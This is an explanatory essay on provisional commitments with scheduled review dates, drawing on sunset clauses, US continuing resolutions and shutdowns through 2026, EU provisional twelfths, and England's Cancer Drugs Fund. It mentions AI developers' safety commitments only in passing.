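# Interim commitments with scheduled review dates, in public policy and in the safety commitments of AI developers

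## What an interim commitment with a review date consists of

An interim commitment is a provisional rule, budget or promise, made while a question it depends on is still open and with a set time for revisiting it. Governments make such commitments when they pass emergency powers for six months, or pay for a medicine while trials continue. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made them by publishing safety promises with some thresholds or definitions still to be set.

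Gersen recounts in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that by the mid-1770s most colonial legislatures in America had standing committees to report on the renewal of temporary laws. The US Constitution limits army appropriations to two years, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in Federalist 26 because it would oblige Congress to reconsider keeping an army and to vote on it in front of the voters. Forcing this kind of public reconsideration is still the main argument for a review date. Gersen points out that the argument is plausible but not obviously right, because a temporary law may be easier to pass in the first place and the debate over its renewal may be more cursory.

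### The six parts

Suppose the residents of a block of flats learn that their basement may flood. Nobody knows how high the groundwater rises in a wet winter. They rent a pump for a year, install a groundwater gauge in the garden, hire a surveyor to interpret the readings, and agree to decide next October whether to keep the pump.

The pump is the provisional content, which is what the residents do in the meantime. Provisional content often includes a placeholder, meaning a number, definition or task that stands in for one nobody has worked out yet. The residents might set the pump to start when water comes within half a metre of the floor, only because that distance sounds safe. Similarly, lawmakers often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training an AI model, as a stand-in for the model's capability, which is harder to measure.

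An interim commitment with a review date has an open question, which is the factual or political question whose answer would settle what the permanent commitment should be. For the residents renting a pump, it is how high the groundwater rises. Many temporary rules have no open question. Gersen separates stopgap laws, which apply while the legislature works out a permanent rule, from laws that expire because legislators expect the problem to pass, as with farm policy in the New Deal. If the residents needed a pump only until the water company repaired a burst main, the rental would be temporary, but there would be nothing to review.

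October is the review date, the calendar date by which they must look at the commitment again. They could instead have used a trigger, an event that sets off a review or a duty, such as the gauge passing a red mark. But a date is certain to arrive, while an event may never happen or may happen too late to be useful, and somebody has to watch for it.

An interim commitment also needs a plan for gathering the evidence its review will use, which is easy to leave out. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes what this involves in *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017). An agency that wants to know whether a rule works needs data from before and after the rule, or from comparable places without it, and it has to exclude other causes. For example, accidents may fall after a safety regulation because the industry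 changed its machinery that year. A programme that both schedules a rule's revision and arranges to gather the knowledge the revision will need is called planned adaptation.

An interim commitment also includes a reviewer. In the basement example, the surveyor interprets and the residents decide, and real arrangements usually divide the job similarly. In American states that periodically review agencies or statutes, legislative staff or state auditors do most of the work, according to the Mercatus Center. They collect data, interview staff and interested parties, and audit the accounts, typically every four to twelve years. The process ends in renewal, renewal with changes, merger with another body, or termination.

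The last part is the default, which is what happens to the commitment if nobody acts by the review date. The rental contract may automatically renew, expire, or switch to a smaller, cheaper pump. Gersen's central observation is that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in this default. He thinks the difference matters a great deal because getting anything through a legislature is so hard.

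### What happens if nobody acts

Several legal devices combine a rule with a promise to review it later, and people mix them up. The quickest way to tell them apart is by the default, which is what happens to the rule if nobody acts.

| Device | What it calls for | If nobody acts | In the basement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset clause | Renewal by a set date | The rule ends | The contract runs out and the firm collects the pump |
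| Review clause | An examination by a set date | The rule stays in force and the examination is overdue | The contract rolls on and the survey is late |
| Reporting duty | A report by a set date, with no decision attached | The rule stays in force and the report is missing | Nobody circulates the readings, and the pump runs as before |
| Trigger | A review or duty once some event occurs | Nothing changes before the event; afterwards a duty exists, if anyone noticed | The water passes the red mark and the residents must meet |
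| Experimental rule | A trial meant to inform a later, more permanent decision | Usually the rule ends, because most trials carry a sunset clause | The trial rental expires, with or without a finding |

The Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* describes two kinds of sunset provision. One is a clause in a single statute that ends it on a given date unless lawmakers renew it. The other is a general sunset law, which puts a whole class of agencies on a rotating schedule. In Texas, an agency whose turn has come closes unless the legislature acts. A rule can also have both a sunset clause and a review clause. Under a British policy set out in a ministerial statement (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2011), ministers had to review a regulation and publish the result within five years. If the regulation also had a sunset clause, they might then need to renew it to keep it in force.

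A review clause on its own is weak because a reviewer who misses the date faces few consequences. An opinion piece in The Hill complains that American agencies rarely answer for skipping the retrospective reviews that statute requires, and that many therefore minimise or ignore the duty. The US health department (HHS) argued in *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2021) that automatic expiry is among the most important ways to get agencies to carry out reviews at all. Its rule therefore used the threat of expiry to force a review. As Brookings' *Agencies should plan now for future efforts to automatically sunset their rules* describes it, a regulation with a significant effect on many small entities would have expired ten years after issue unless the department had assessed it. The department later withdrew the rule. Berlin's *Feds Scrap TMA-Opposed SUNSET Regulation-Review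 Rule* reports that the Texas Medical Association had opposed it on the grounds that reviewing thousands of regulations would pull staff away from the pandemic.

Experimental rules differ from the others in the table because their purpose defines them and their default varies. Gubler (2014), in *Experimental Rules*, used the term for rules that end automatically and exist to generate data for the long-run decision. In a report for ACUS, Gubler counted any rule that an agency adopts, from the outset, to learn something for a more permanent decision, whether or not it has an expiry date. Ranchordás (2015), in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, adds that such rules apply on a small scale and that an evaluation follows at the end. She also describes the sunrise clause, the opposite of a sunset clause. It brings a provision into force only after a certain date and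 once certain conditions hold, so the provision never starts if nobody acts to meet those conditions.

### A two-year example

In the basement example, the strict safeguard is the pump, which costs £1,000 a year. The lax rule is going without it, which costs nothing if the flood risk is low and £4,000 a year in damage if the risk is high. The probability that the risk is high is 0.3, and the risk stays the same for both years.

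The lax rule therefore costs 0.3 × 40 = 12 a year on average. Keeping the strict rule for two years costs 20 and keeping the lax rule costs 24, so if residents could never learn anything new, they should keep the pump.

Suppose instead that they rent the pump for one year and learn from the October review whether the risk is high or low. The first year costs 10. In the second year they return the pump if the risk is low and keep it if the risk is high, which costs 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, for a total of 13. The saving of 7 comes entirely from the cases in which the risk is low and they return the pump.

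Reviews fail, though. The surveyor is ill, or the readings are ambiguous, or the meeting doesn't happen. Let q be the probability that the review settles the question in time. With probability 1 − q it doesn't, and the default decides the second year. If the strict rule continues, the expected cost is

$$10 + 3q + 10(1-q) = 20 - 7q.$$

If the strict rule lapses into the lax one, it is

$$10 + 3q + 12(1-q) = 22 - 9q.$$

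| Chance that the review succeeds | Strict rule continues | Strict rule lapses | Permanent strictness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| 2/9 | 18.4 | 20 | 20 |
| 1/2 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 20 |

If the strict rule continues by default, scheduling a review can't leave the residents worse off than making the rule permanent, apart from the cost of the review itself. If the rule lapses by default, they can end up worse off, and the arrangement is better than permanent strictness only when q exceeds 2/9, about 22 per cent. At any q, the lapsing default costs 2(1 − q) more than the continuing one. Continuing is the better default here only because the strict rule costs less on present knowledge. If the chance of high risk were 0.2, the lax rule would cost 8 a year and lapsing would be the better default.

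But q is unlikely to be the same under both defaults. People turn up to a meeting if they will lose the pump by staying at home, and the health department makes the same argument for automatic expiry. Suppose a self-renewing contract gives the review a 30 per cent chance of success, for an expected cost of 17.9. A contract that lapses has a lower expected cost if it raises that chance above roughly 46 per cent. Whether the threat of expiry has so large an effect is an empirical question.

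The review also has a cost, r, for the surveyor and the meetings. Under the continuing default, the review is worth holding only when r is below 7q. With an even chance of success, that limit is 3.5, a third of a year's pump rental. Under the lapsing default, the arrangement beats permanent strictness only when r is below 9q − 2, which is 2.5 at the same odds. A longer horizon justifies spending more on a review, since over ten years a successful one saves 63 instead of 7. ACUS's *Regulatory Experimentation* (2017), a committee draft, recommended that agencies consider a similar calculation, using the cost of a trial and the chance that the rule fails to work out how large the benefits of success would have to be.

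The gauge example assumes that the residents can learn about the flood risk while the pump is running. Often, though, people can find out what a lax rule does only by adopting it. If a winter without the pump would reveal the risk for certain, starting lax costs 12 + 3 = 15, which is less than the cost of starting strict whenever the gauge has less than a 5/7 chance of revealing the risk. *Learning Through Policy Variation* (Listokin 2008) builds a general argument on this logic. In its example, the old policy yields 50 a year. The new one costs 20 to introduce and yields 120 a year with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing, so on average it looks much worse. But at a discount rate of 10 per cent, trying the new policy first is worth about 586, against 500 for keeping the old one, because a failed policy can be dropped after a year while a successful one can be kept indefinitely. If the new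 policy takes four years to evaluate, trying it is worth only about 495, slightly less than keeping the old one.

All of this depends on decisions being reversible. Suppose that, if the risk is high, one winter without pumping also cracks the foundations, a one-time loss of 100 that no later decision can undo. The lapsing arrangement then costs 52 − 39q and beats permanent strictness only if the review has a better than 82 per cent chance of success. The lax trial costs 45, which rules it out. Listokin accepts that irreversibility reverses his conclusion, though he thinks unrecoverable spending is a more important source of irreversibility than catastrophe. If the residents had bought the pump outright, for example, the October meeting would have had much less to decide. The ACUS draft steered agencies towards experiments whose failure was unlikely to be catastrophic.

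The example also treats the residents as one person. In a real building, the ground-floor owners want the pump and the top-floor owners resent paying for it, and the default determines which side gains by stalling. If the contract lapses without a decision, an opponent of the pump need only keep the meeting from reaching one, and a supporter can do the same if the contract renews automatically. So q depends partly on what the participants choose to do.

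The example also doesn't allow for a reviewer with an interest in the outcome, such as a surveyor who works for the pump company. Such a review could settle the question wrongly, which may be worse than leaving it open. Spitzer and Talley (2014), in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*, modelled regulators whose decisions judges can overturn, and concluded that the regulators are plausibly too keen on field experiments and the judges too resistant to them.

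### Learning and compromise

People make interim commitments because they lack information or disagree. Gersen says legislators choose temporary laws partly for political reasons and partly for policy reasons.

The motive in the arithmetic is learning. Gersen extends it to newly discovered dangers, where the public may be overreacting and legislators can't easily refuse to act. A temporary law lets them respond at once and postpone the long-term commitment until the alarm has faded. He warns that better information at the review date is no use if legislators ignore it.

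Under the compromise motive, the date is there to get both sides to agree. The top-floor owners accept a year of pumping because they expect to win the vote next October, and the ground-floor owners accept it because they expect everyone to be used to the pump by then. Gauge readings can't settle their dispute, because it is about who pays. Scott Wallsten, in the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End*, argues that much of what governments call experimentation is like this. Sponsors call a programme an experiment when opponents would block a permanent one. Once it starts, firms and officials organise themselves around it long before clear evidence arrives, and each side then pays for studies that support its own position. If the programme continues by default unless someone proves it has failed, he expects it to continue almost every time. He allows that some experiments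 do end, typically those that never built up a strong constituency or that gave their beneficiaries an alternative.

The motives call for different designs. When the purpose is to learn, the interval should match the time the evidence takes, and someone should write down beforehand which finding would change the rule. The reviewer should have no stake in the answer, and the default should be whatever looks best on present knowledge, unless another default would raise the odds of a real review enough to justify its drawbacks. A compromise needs a date that both sides regard as fair, perhaps just after an election, and a default bad enough for both that neither gains by stalling. The parties have to make the decision themselves, so an independent reviewer has little to offer them.

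Problems arise when a design meant for one purpose is used for the other. A one-year sunset clause will make quarrelling owners renegotiate, but if the open question is about groundwater and takes five winters to answer, they will renew the contract every October knowing no more than they did the year before. This is serial extension, the repeated renewal of an interim commitment without settling the open question. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD) similarly argues that sunset clauses in emergency laws protect people only if they are well drafted and accompanied by a substantive review. Scholars disagree about how often temporary laws produce learning in practice, and rules designed purely for learning seem to be rare. Gubler found that, over ten years, many US agencies adopted the kind of experimental rule he describes less than 1 per cent of the time. He attributes this partly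 to interest groups seeing less value in a rule that is due to expire.

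## Provisional budgets in the United States and the European Union

The United States government runs on a provisional budget for part of almost every year. Its fiscal year begins on 1 October, and by then Congress is supposed to pass 12 appropriations acts that set how much each agency may spend and on what. When the acts are late, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution (CR), a temporary law that lets agencies keep spending at roughly last year's level until a fixed date. If Congress has passed nothing further by that date, most activities that depended on the CR have to stop. In the European Union, when the budget is late, spending continues month by month under a cap, without a vote.

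In both systems, the parties have yet to agree on how much to spend on each activity, and last year's figure serves as a placeholder. No forthcoming evidence will settle the question, because the parties mostly disagree about priorities. Provisional budgets are therefore interim commitments of the compromise kind. Failing to agree has painful consequences in the United States and mild ones in the European Union, so comparing the two gives a rough test of the popular claim that people will settle in time if failing to settle hurts enough.

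### How a continuing resolution works

The continuing resolution (CR) in force in early December 2026 provides money from the start of fiscal 2027 in October through 11 December. President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Its main terms appear in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A—Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), a text from the week before the Senate passed the bill.

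The first term is the rate. Agencies may continue what they were doing in fiscal 2026 at the rate that year's acts allowed. As the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) explains, the usual method is to take the annual amount and multiply it by the fraction of the year that the CR covers. From 1 October to 11 December is 72 days, so a programme that had $100 million last year may spend about

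$$100 \times \frac{72}{365} \approx 19.7 \text{ million dollars.}$$

The second restriction bars agencies from using the money to start or resume anything that had no funding in fiscal 2026, and bars the Defense Department from raising production rates. A related clause stops programmes that normally hand out most of their grants in October from doing so. These restrictions keep the decision open, since Congress would have less to decide if agencies had already committed the year's money.

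Budget officials call the listed exceptions anomalies. A food programme for mothers and young children may spend at the rate needed to keep its current participants enrolled. The Census Bureau may keep expanding its preparations for the 2030 census. The Navy may cover cost overruns on ships from earlier years, up to a stated limit for each programme. The largest limit is about $567 million, for Columbia-class submarines.

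Provisional funding for an activity ends when Congress funds the activity in a full-year act, when Congress passes the relevant act without funding the activity, or on 11 December, whichever comes first.

If Congress has passed nothing else by 11 December, a funding gap begins. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026) describes the consequences. The Antideficiency Act generally forbids agencies to commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated, with exceptions for work such as protecting life and property. Agencies therefore begin to shut down and furlough most of the affected staff, while staff in excepted jobs keep working without pay. Since 2019 the law has provided for both groups to receive back pay once the gap ends.

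### How often Congress uses them, and what they cost

The Congressional Research Service found that Congress passed 207 CRs between fiscal 1977 and fiscal 2025 and went without them in only three of those 49 years. Congress has needed them in both years since. From fiscal 1998 onwards, it passed an average of nearly five interim CRs a year, and agencies spent an average of 118 days on provisional money before Congress settled full-year funding. But the number and length of CRs varied widely. Congress passed 21 to cover 82 days in fiscal 2001, and a single interim CR covered 178 days in fiscal 2013.

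In four of those years (2007, 2011, 2013 and 2025), Congress ended the process with another CR that covered most or all of the budget through the end of September. The previous year's figures, with some exceptions, then became the budget for much of the government.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has studied the effects of continuing resolutions (CRs) several times. In *Continuing Resolutions* (2009), a GAO study of six agencies, officials most often reported delayed hiring and repeated work, such as issuing several grants or contracts where one would have done. The amount of extra work depended largely on the number and length of the CRs. After a long CR, agencies also had to rush to carry out the rest of the year's budget. GAO's *Budget Issues* (2018) again listed delays and rework in contracts, grants and hiring.

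Three civilian departments told the auditors about slow hiring, uncertainty and paperwork, but GAO's *Federal Budget* reports that they kept providing services without major disruption. Defence seems to suffer more, because weapons programmes depend on new contracts and rising production. Of the 74 acquisition programmes GAO surveyed for a report published in January 2026, 36 reported effects on their schedules. The auditors added that the damage often can't be measured precisely with the available data. Most of the evidence comes from officials describing their own programmes, and those officials would naturally like more flexible funding.

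Agencies have also adapted to late budgets. An earlier GAO review found that the armed services write service contracts to start after the first quarter of the fiscal year and put off inessential purchases and training. Defence officials called this inefficient and said it had become routine. I think the fact that it is routine matters more for Congress's incentives, because legislators face fewer consequences for passing a budget late once agencies have planned around it.

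### From the 2025 shutdown to December 2026

The full-year CR for fiscal 2025 ran out on 30 September 2025, and Congress had passed none of the 12 acts for the following year. Senate Democrats repeatedly blocked another stopgap advanced by House Republicans, so a government-wide shutdown began on 1 October. Agencies furloughed roughly 900,000 people. The shutdown lasted 42 full days, longer than any before it, and ended on 12 November with a law that contained three of the 12 full-year acts and a CR to 30 January 2026 for the other nine. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* describes the law's provisions on back pay and layoffs.

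Congress finished three more acts in January and then missed the new date for the remaining six. After a three-day gap, it passed five of them and funded the Department of Homeland Security only until 13 February. It missed that date too, and the department went without regular funding for 75 full days, until 30 April. The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers hopeful about avoiding gov't shutdown before Dec 11 deadline* attributes the three shutdowns to gridlock over Trump's policies, including mass deportation. Yet the law that ended the longest shutdown left out the most disputed part of the budget, funding for the department's two main immigration enforcement agencies, which already had money from an earlier law.

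For fiscal 2027, the House passed a stopgap funding bill in July and the Senate passed its own on 8 August. According to Legislative Procedure's *Summer Action on Continuing Resolutions Is Extraordinary*, these were the only continuing resolutions since fiscal 1977 that carried funding into a new fiscal year and passed a chamber before September. The Senate passed its version by 90 votes to 6, and the House then approved it by 370 to 48. Mondaq's *Washington's New Deadline*, which reports the votes, judged that Congress had postponed the funding dispute without settling it.

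That judgement has held up so far. On 30 November none of the 12 acts for fiscal 2027 was law, and the House had passed three and the Senate none (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still*). Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said he heard nobody talking about finishing them (quoted in Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). By 2 December negotiators were converging on another stopgap of about three months, into late March. The main obstacle was a Democratic demand for limits on military action against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits on Iran military*. The White House budget office had already sent Congress a list of exceptions for a CR running to 31 March, a sign of where things are heading, according to Akin's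 *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

Some of the delay is deliberate. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and take over in January. They accept the delay because a short continuing resolution would give them considerably more influence over the final appropriations acts than they have now (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, would prefer a package that lasts until 30 September.

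### Whether a painful default forces agreement

Before 1980, American agencies in a funding gap cut back on things like travel and new contracts but mostly kept working, and Congress approved their spending afterwards. In two opinions, issued in 1980 and January 1981, Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti interpreted the Antideficiency Act as requiring agencies to begin closing during a gap. Adding up the yearly figures in the two Congressional Research Service reports gives a crude before-and-after comparison.

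| Fiscal years | What agencies did in a gap | Gaps | Average length | Longest | Full-year acts in place by 1 October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1977–1980 | Mostly kept working | 6 | 11 days | 17 days | 30 of 52 (58%) |
| 1981–1995 | Began to close, if the gap lasted long enough | 9 | 2 days | 3 days | 44 of 195 (23%) |
| 1996–2026 | Began to close, if the gap lasted long enough | 8 | 25 days | 75 days | 38 of 380 (10%) |

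Once a gap meant closure, Congress ended gaps in a couple of days, often over a weekend, as a believer in painful defaults would predict. But the share of acts in place by the 1 October deadline fell, and fell again later. The opinions may have had nothing to do with the decline, since four years is a short baseline and American politics changed in many other ways. Still, these numbers show little sign that the threat of closure produces punctual budgets.

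A harsher penalty for missing the deadline might not make a party settle. Suppose a party rates the harm of conceding the disputed item at 5, of three more months under a CR at 1, and of a shutdown at 20. It will choose the CR, and would still do so if it rated a shutdown at 200, because the penalty for a lapse doesn't affect the choice between extending and settling. The party would settle only if an extension were worse for it than conceding, or if extensions were forbidden. The threat of closure gives Congress a strong reason to pass some measure by the deadline, and the easiest one to pass is usually another extension. Between fiscal 2000 and fiscal 2023, Congress passed a CR 22 times on the day after the previous one expired.

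Extensions run into trouble when one side won't vote for them without getting something in return. Because a CR has to pass, legislators try to attach other measures to it. The package under discussion in December 2026 might include a defence policy bill, a farm bill, a delay to a ban on many hemp products and a tax break for film production, as well as the limits on action in Iran. In a shutdown, each side waits for the other to give way, and this can last a long time if each expects the other to take the blame.

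Congress has also eased some of the hardship that shutdowns cause. During the 2013 shutdown it paid the armed forces through a separate law, and it has since guaranteed furloughed workers their back pay. These measures are humane, but they also reduce the pressure that is supposed to end a shutdown.

Some evidence suggests that shutdowns push Congress to finish its budgets on time. Congress last passed every regular appropriations act on time for fiscal 1997, the year after two shutdowns totaling 26 days, and the memory of those shutdowns may have helped. After funding gaps totaling 120 days in fiscal 2026, however, Congress acted early only to pass an extension. Nobody can observe how late the budgets would have been without the threat of a shutdown, and they might have been even later.

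### The European rule of provisional twelfths

The EU's annual budget needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit. If they disagree, a conciliation committee has 21 days to find a joint text, and if it fails, the European Commission has to propose a new draft. If the financial year begins before a budget is agreed, Article 315 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies automatically. According to the Council of the EU's *The EU budget*, the Union may then spend each month, under each chapter of the budget, no more than one twelfth of the previous year's amount or of the amount in the draft budget, "whichever is smaller".

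Suppose a budget line had €120 million last year and the draft gives it €96 million. One twelfth of last year's amount is €10 million and one twelfth of the draft is €8 million, so the cap is the lower of the two, €8 million a month. If the negotiators take three months to agree, spending on the line can reach at most €24 million. Had the draft proposed an increase to €150 million, the cap would have been €10 million a month, last year's rate. A new programme gets nothing, however much the draft would give it. Proposed cuts therefore apply immediately, while increases take effect only once the budget is agreed. Some American CRs have used a similar formula. The first one for fiscal 1999 generally took the lowest of the amounts in the bills the two chambers had passed, the president's request and the previous year's level.

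The argument for this default is that when negotiations fail, staff keep working, existing programmes keep some money, and neither side can demand an unrelated concession in exchange for keeping offices open. Members of Congress have proposed an American equivalent, an automatic CR that would take effect whenever appropriations ran out, but Congress has never adopted one permanently.

There is little evidence from the EU that a mild default removes the incentive to agree on a budget. The European Parliament's *The budgetary procedure* counts only four uses of provisional twelfths, the first two in 1980 and 1985. The comparison with the United States makes the EU look better than it should, however, because the EU's annual budget has to comply with a financial framework that lasts at least five years, and governments have many of their largest disputes over that framework instead. The EU's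 record still shows that budgets can usually be agreed on time without the threat of a shutdown, though it doesn't prove that the mild default is the reason.

A mild default reduces the pressure to settle, as the longer American gaps before 1980 suggest. It also favours anyone content with last year's amounts, or with a cut in the draft, because they can afford to wait, while supporters of a new programme get nothing until the budget passes. In 2020, Agence Europe reported that provisional twelfths would leave the EU unable to finance its new programmes or its recovery plan, and that cohesion spending, which supports poorer regions, could fall by 50 to 75 per cent. The same problem would affect any budget meant to grow quickly, such as an AI developer's allocation of computing power to safety research.

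The default can also fall between a shutdown and full funding. The deal that ended the first shutdown of fiscal 1996 funded agencies at 75 per cent of their previous level if pending bills would have abolished them, and the first continuing resolution for fiscal 2012 cut the previous year's rate by about 1.5 per cent. A legislature could go further and let spending continue automatically, at a rate that drops each time it misses a deadline. Offices would stay open, and delay would have more consequences than it does now. But the side that wants lower spending could get much of what it wants by refusing to agree. To press both sides equally, the default would also have to take away something that side values, and there is no obvious way to do that with a formula based on last year's budget.

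## Paying for medicines while the evidence is collected

Health services often have to decide whether to pay for a cancer drug before anyone knows how much longer it keeps patients alive. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) makes that decision, and the NHS has to fund whatever NICE recommends. More evidence can show whether patients on a drug live longer, though it can't settle how much a legislature should spend on submarines. Medicines are therefore a better case than budgets for seeing whether people learn from an interim commitment.

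England has run two versions of its Cancer Drugs Fund. The first began in October 2010 and paid for drugs without requiring useful data on results or setting a date to decide on each drug. The second began in July 2016 and pays for promising drugs for a limited time while companies and the NHS collect specified data. NICE then appraises each drug again.

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. At the time of the first fund, it usually recommended a drug if each extra QALY cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000, or up to £50,000 for some drugs given near the end of life, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015). If a new drug costs £40,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds two QALYs, it costs £20,000 per QALY and meets the threshold, but if it adds only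 half a QALY, it costs £80,000 per QALY and does not. A trial that has followed patients for only a year may not show which is true. If the company cut the extra cost to £12,500, the drug would meet the threshold even if it added only half a QALY, at £25,000 per QALY, so a lower price can make up for weak evidence.

### The first fund

The government set up the first fund after a review found that the UK used new cancer drugs at about 45 per cent of the average rate in 13 similar countries. Ministers meant the fund to last until March 2014. By then they expected to have value-based pricing, which would set a drug's price according to its clinical and wider social benefits. The open question was therefore how to price drugs, which treating more patients would not answer. The government never introduced value-based pricing. It agreed a revised version of the old pricing scheme with the industry,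 and in September 2013 ministers extended the fund to March 2016.

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, set out what the fund cost:

| Financial year | Budget (£ million) | Cost (£ million) | Patients approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010–11 (six months) | 50 | 38 | 2,780 |
| 2011–12 | 200 | 108 | 11,800 |
| 2012–13 | 200 | 175 | 15,460 |
| 2013–14 | 200 | 231 | 19,560 |
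| 2014–15 | 280 | 416 | 24,780 |

The fund overspent by £167 million in the last two years. NHS England, which ran it from 2013, postponed some planned spending on primary care to help cover the overspend. More than half of the growth in cost over those years came from a higher average cost per patient. By 2014–15 the temporary fund was supporting almost one in five patients who started a new chemotherapy treatment.

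About half of the patients the fund supported between April 2013 and March 2015 received drugs that NICE had assessed and declined to recommend. NICE had turned down some of those drugs for lack of robust data and others because they cost too much. A company whose drug was too expensive for NICE could sell it to the fund instead, so the company had less reason to lower the price. An independent taskforce on cancer services made much the same complaint in 2015 and recommended reform.

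The health department knew from the start that it needed data on how patients fared, and planned to collect them from April 2012. But hospitals didn't have to submit any until April 2014. Even in 2014–15, 93 per cent of the records they sent had no summary of the outcome, and the national dataset couldn't separate the fund's patients from others on chemotherapy. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee (2015) opened a hearing in November 2015 by saying that nobody knew the fund's effect on outcomes because officials had failed to collect the data.

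Researchers had to judge the fund by other means. Aggarwal and colleagues (2017) examined the 47 uses of 29 drugs that the fund covered in January 2015. *EMA and NICE Appraisal Processes for Cancer Drugs* quotes their conclusion that most of those uses rested on studies with "minimal to no benefit in survival". Those studies don't show how the fund's own patients did, and a drug can be worth having for other reasons, such as relief of symptoms. The National Audit Office cites other researchers, who estimated the fund's benefit in 2013–14 at about 3,000 QALYs, assuming that the drugs extended life by three months on average. At that year's cost, this is about £77,000 per QALY. They thought the same money could have done five times as much good elsewhere in the NHS.

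Officials could remove drugs from the fund from the beginning, and they first did so to control costs in March 2015. A panel had rescored the 45 lowest-rated drug uses on the list and 10 candidates for entry, and companies could offer discounts to improve their drugs' scores. NHS England announced in January that it would drop 25 of the 85 uses on the list, and it confirmed the removal of 19. Patients already on the drugs could stay on them. Applications for some drugs rose before the removal date, and companies' appeals delayed other removals, so NHS England saved less than it had hoped. By July it again expected to overspend, by £70 million, and in September it proposed removing 23 more uses.

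When the redesigned fund took over, NICE began to reassess 35 drugs from the old one. Citeline's *NICE Reassessing Old CDF Drugs On Value-For-Money Basis* reports three provisional rejections and two approvals among the early results. Both approvals came after the manufacturers, which now risked losing NHS funding altogether, offered further price cuts.

### How a managed access agreement works

The redesigned fund relies on managed access agreements, time-limited contracts to pay for a drug while the evidence is collected. NICE's *Managed access* sets out the procedure.

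It begins when an appraisal leaves too much doubt for routine funding. NICE identifies the uncertainties, which might include how long patients survive after the trial ends, or how the drug compares with the treatment they would otherwise receive. It then considers whether more data could resolve them within a set period, and whether collecting the data would burden patients or hospitals too much. The drug must also have a plausible chance of proving cost-effective. In the £40,000 example, a drug that might add two QALYs could qualify, but one that would add at most half a QALY could not.

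The parties next settle a data collection agreement. It specifies which patients may have the drug, what clinicians will assess and record, and who will analyse the data. It lasts for the shortest time that would produce enough data, up to five years. In a separate commercial agreement, the company and NHS England fix a price that protects the NHS in case the drug works less well than hoped. The details are confidential, though NHS England describes the discounts as significant.

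While patients receive the drug, an oversight group meets regularly to check whether the data are arriving and are good enough. Its members can include NICE and NHS England staff, clinicians, patient organisations and the company. The company therefore helps produce the evidence, but NICE makes the decision.

At the end date, data collection stops and NICE appraises the drug again. It can recommend routine funding, sometimes for a narrower group of patients, or refuse it. If NICE refuses, patients already on the drug keep it, but the NHS stops routinely funding it for new ones, as the health minister Baroness Merron explained in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cancer* (2026).

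If the company doesn't submit complete evidence, NICE ends the review and the drug gets no routine funding, but if NICE is late, the drug generally stays in the fund until the new guidance is ready. The five-year limit on data collection therefore doesn't guarantee a decision within five years. A company has a strong reason to take part in the review, but less reason to speed it up if it expects a lower price or a refusal.

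The criteria for judging a drug can also change while it is in the fund. In 2022 NICE replaced its special allowance for end-of-life treatments with one based on the severity of the disease, and it applies the new method even to drugs that entered the fund under the old one. Merron defended this as consistent and fair across all appraisals. From the company's side, though, the agreement is incomplete, because it fixes the data to be collected but not the standard the drug must meet.

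### One therapy from entry to exit

Tecartus (brexucabtagene autoleucel) treats mantle cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer, in patients whose disease has returned or resisted earlier treatment. A laboratory re-engineers the patient's immune cells to attack the cancer, and doctors infuse them once. The US list price was $373,000. In the trial behind its American approval, 87 per cent of patients responded and 62 per cent had a complete response, according to The Pharma Letter's *FDA green lights another Kite CAR-T therapy, Tecartus for MCL*. The trial had no comparison group, so it could not show how long similar patients would have lived without the therapy.

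The NHS began offering Tecartus through the fund in 2021. In another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cancer* (2026), Merron said that 202 patients had received it for this cancer. In December 2025 NICE issued final draft guidance against routine funding, *Brexucabtagene autoleucel for treating relapsed or refractory mantle cell lymphoma* (2025). According to The Independent's *Fury over decision to axe 'last hope' cancer treatment from NHS*, NICE decided this because the therapy hadn't worked as well in practice as in trials. The same document records testimony that patients who had received it through the fund found it life-changing.

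Three charities (Anthony Nolan, Blood Cancer UK and Lymphoma Action, 2026) appealed in January, partly on grounds of unfairness, including a lack of transparency in the committee's reasoning. Pinches warned that without Tecartus most of these patients would have only palliative care (*Drug regulator must look again at CAR T-cell treatment*, 2026). An MP asked ministers to make sure that patients could still get Tecartus, and the minister replied that the decision was NICE's (Parallel Parliament, *Blood Cancer*, 2026). In June NICE agreed to reconsider (Anthony Nolan, *Charities and patients welcome NICE decision to reconsider the removal*, 2026). In August 2026 NICE still listed Tecartus as in managed access, more than five years after it had entered.

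The decision is still hard, even with better evidence. *Real-World Brexu-cel Results in MCL Mirror Trials; Cost, QOL Data Lag* (Jeremias, 2026) reports pooled results from routine practice, in which 88 per cent of patients responded and median survival was 40.3 months. These results are close to the trial's, though somewhat worse. Data on cost and quality of life, which NICE needs to calculate the cost per QALY, remain scarce.

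### What the reviews decided and what they learned

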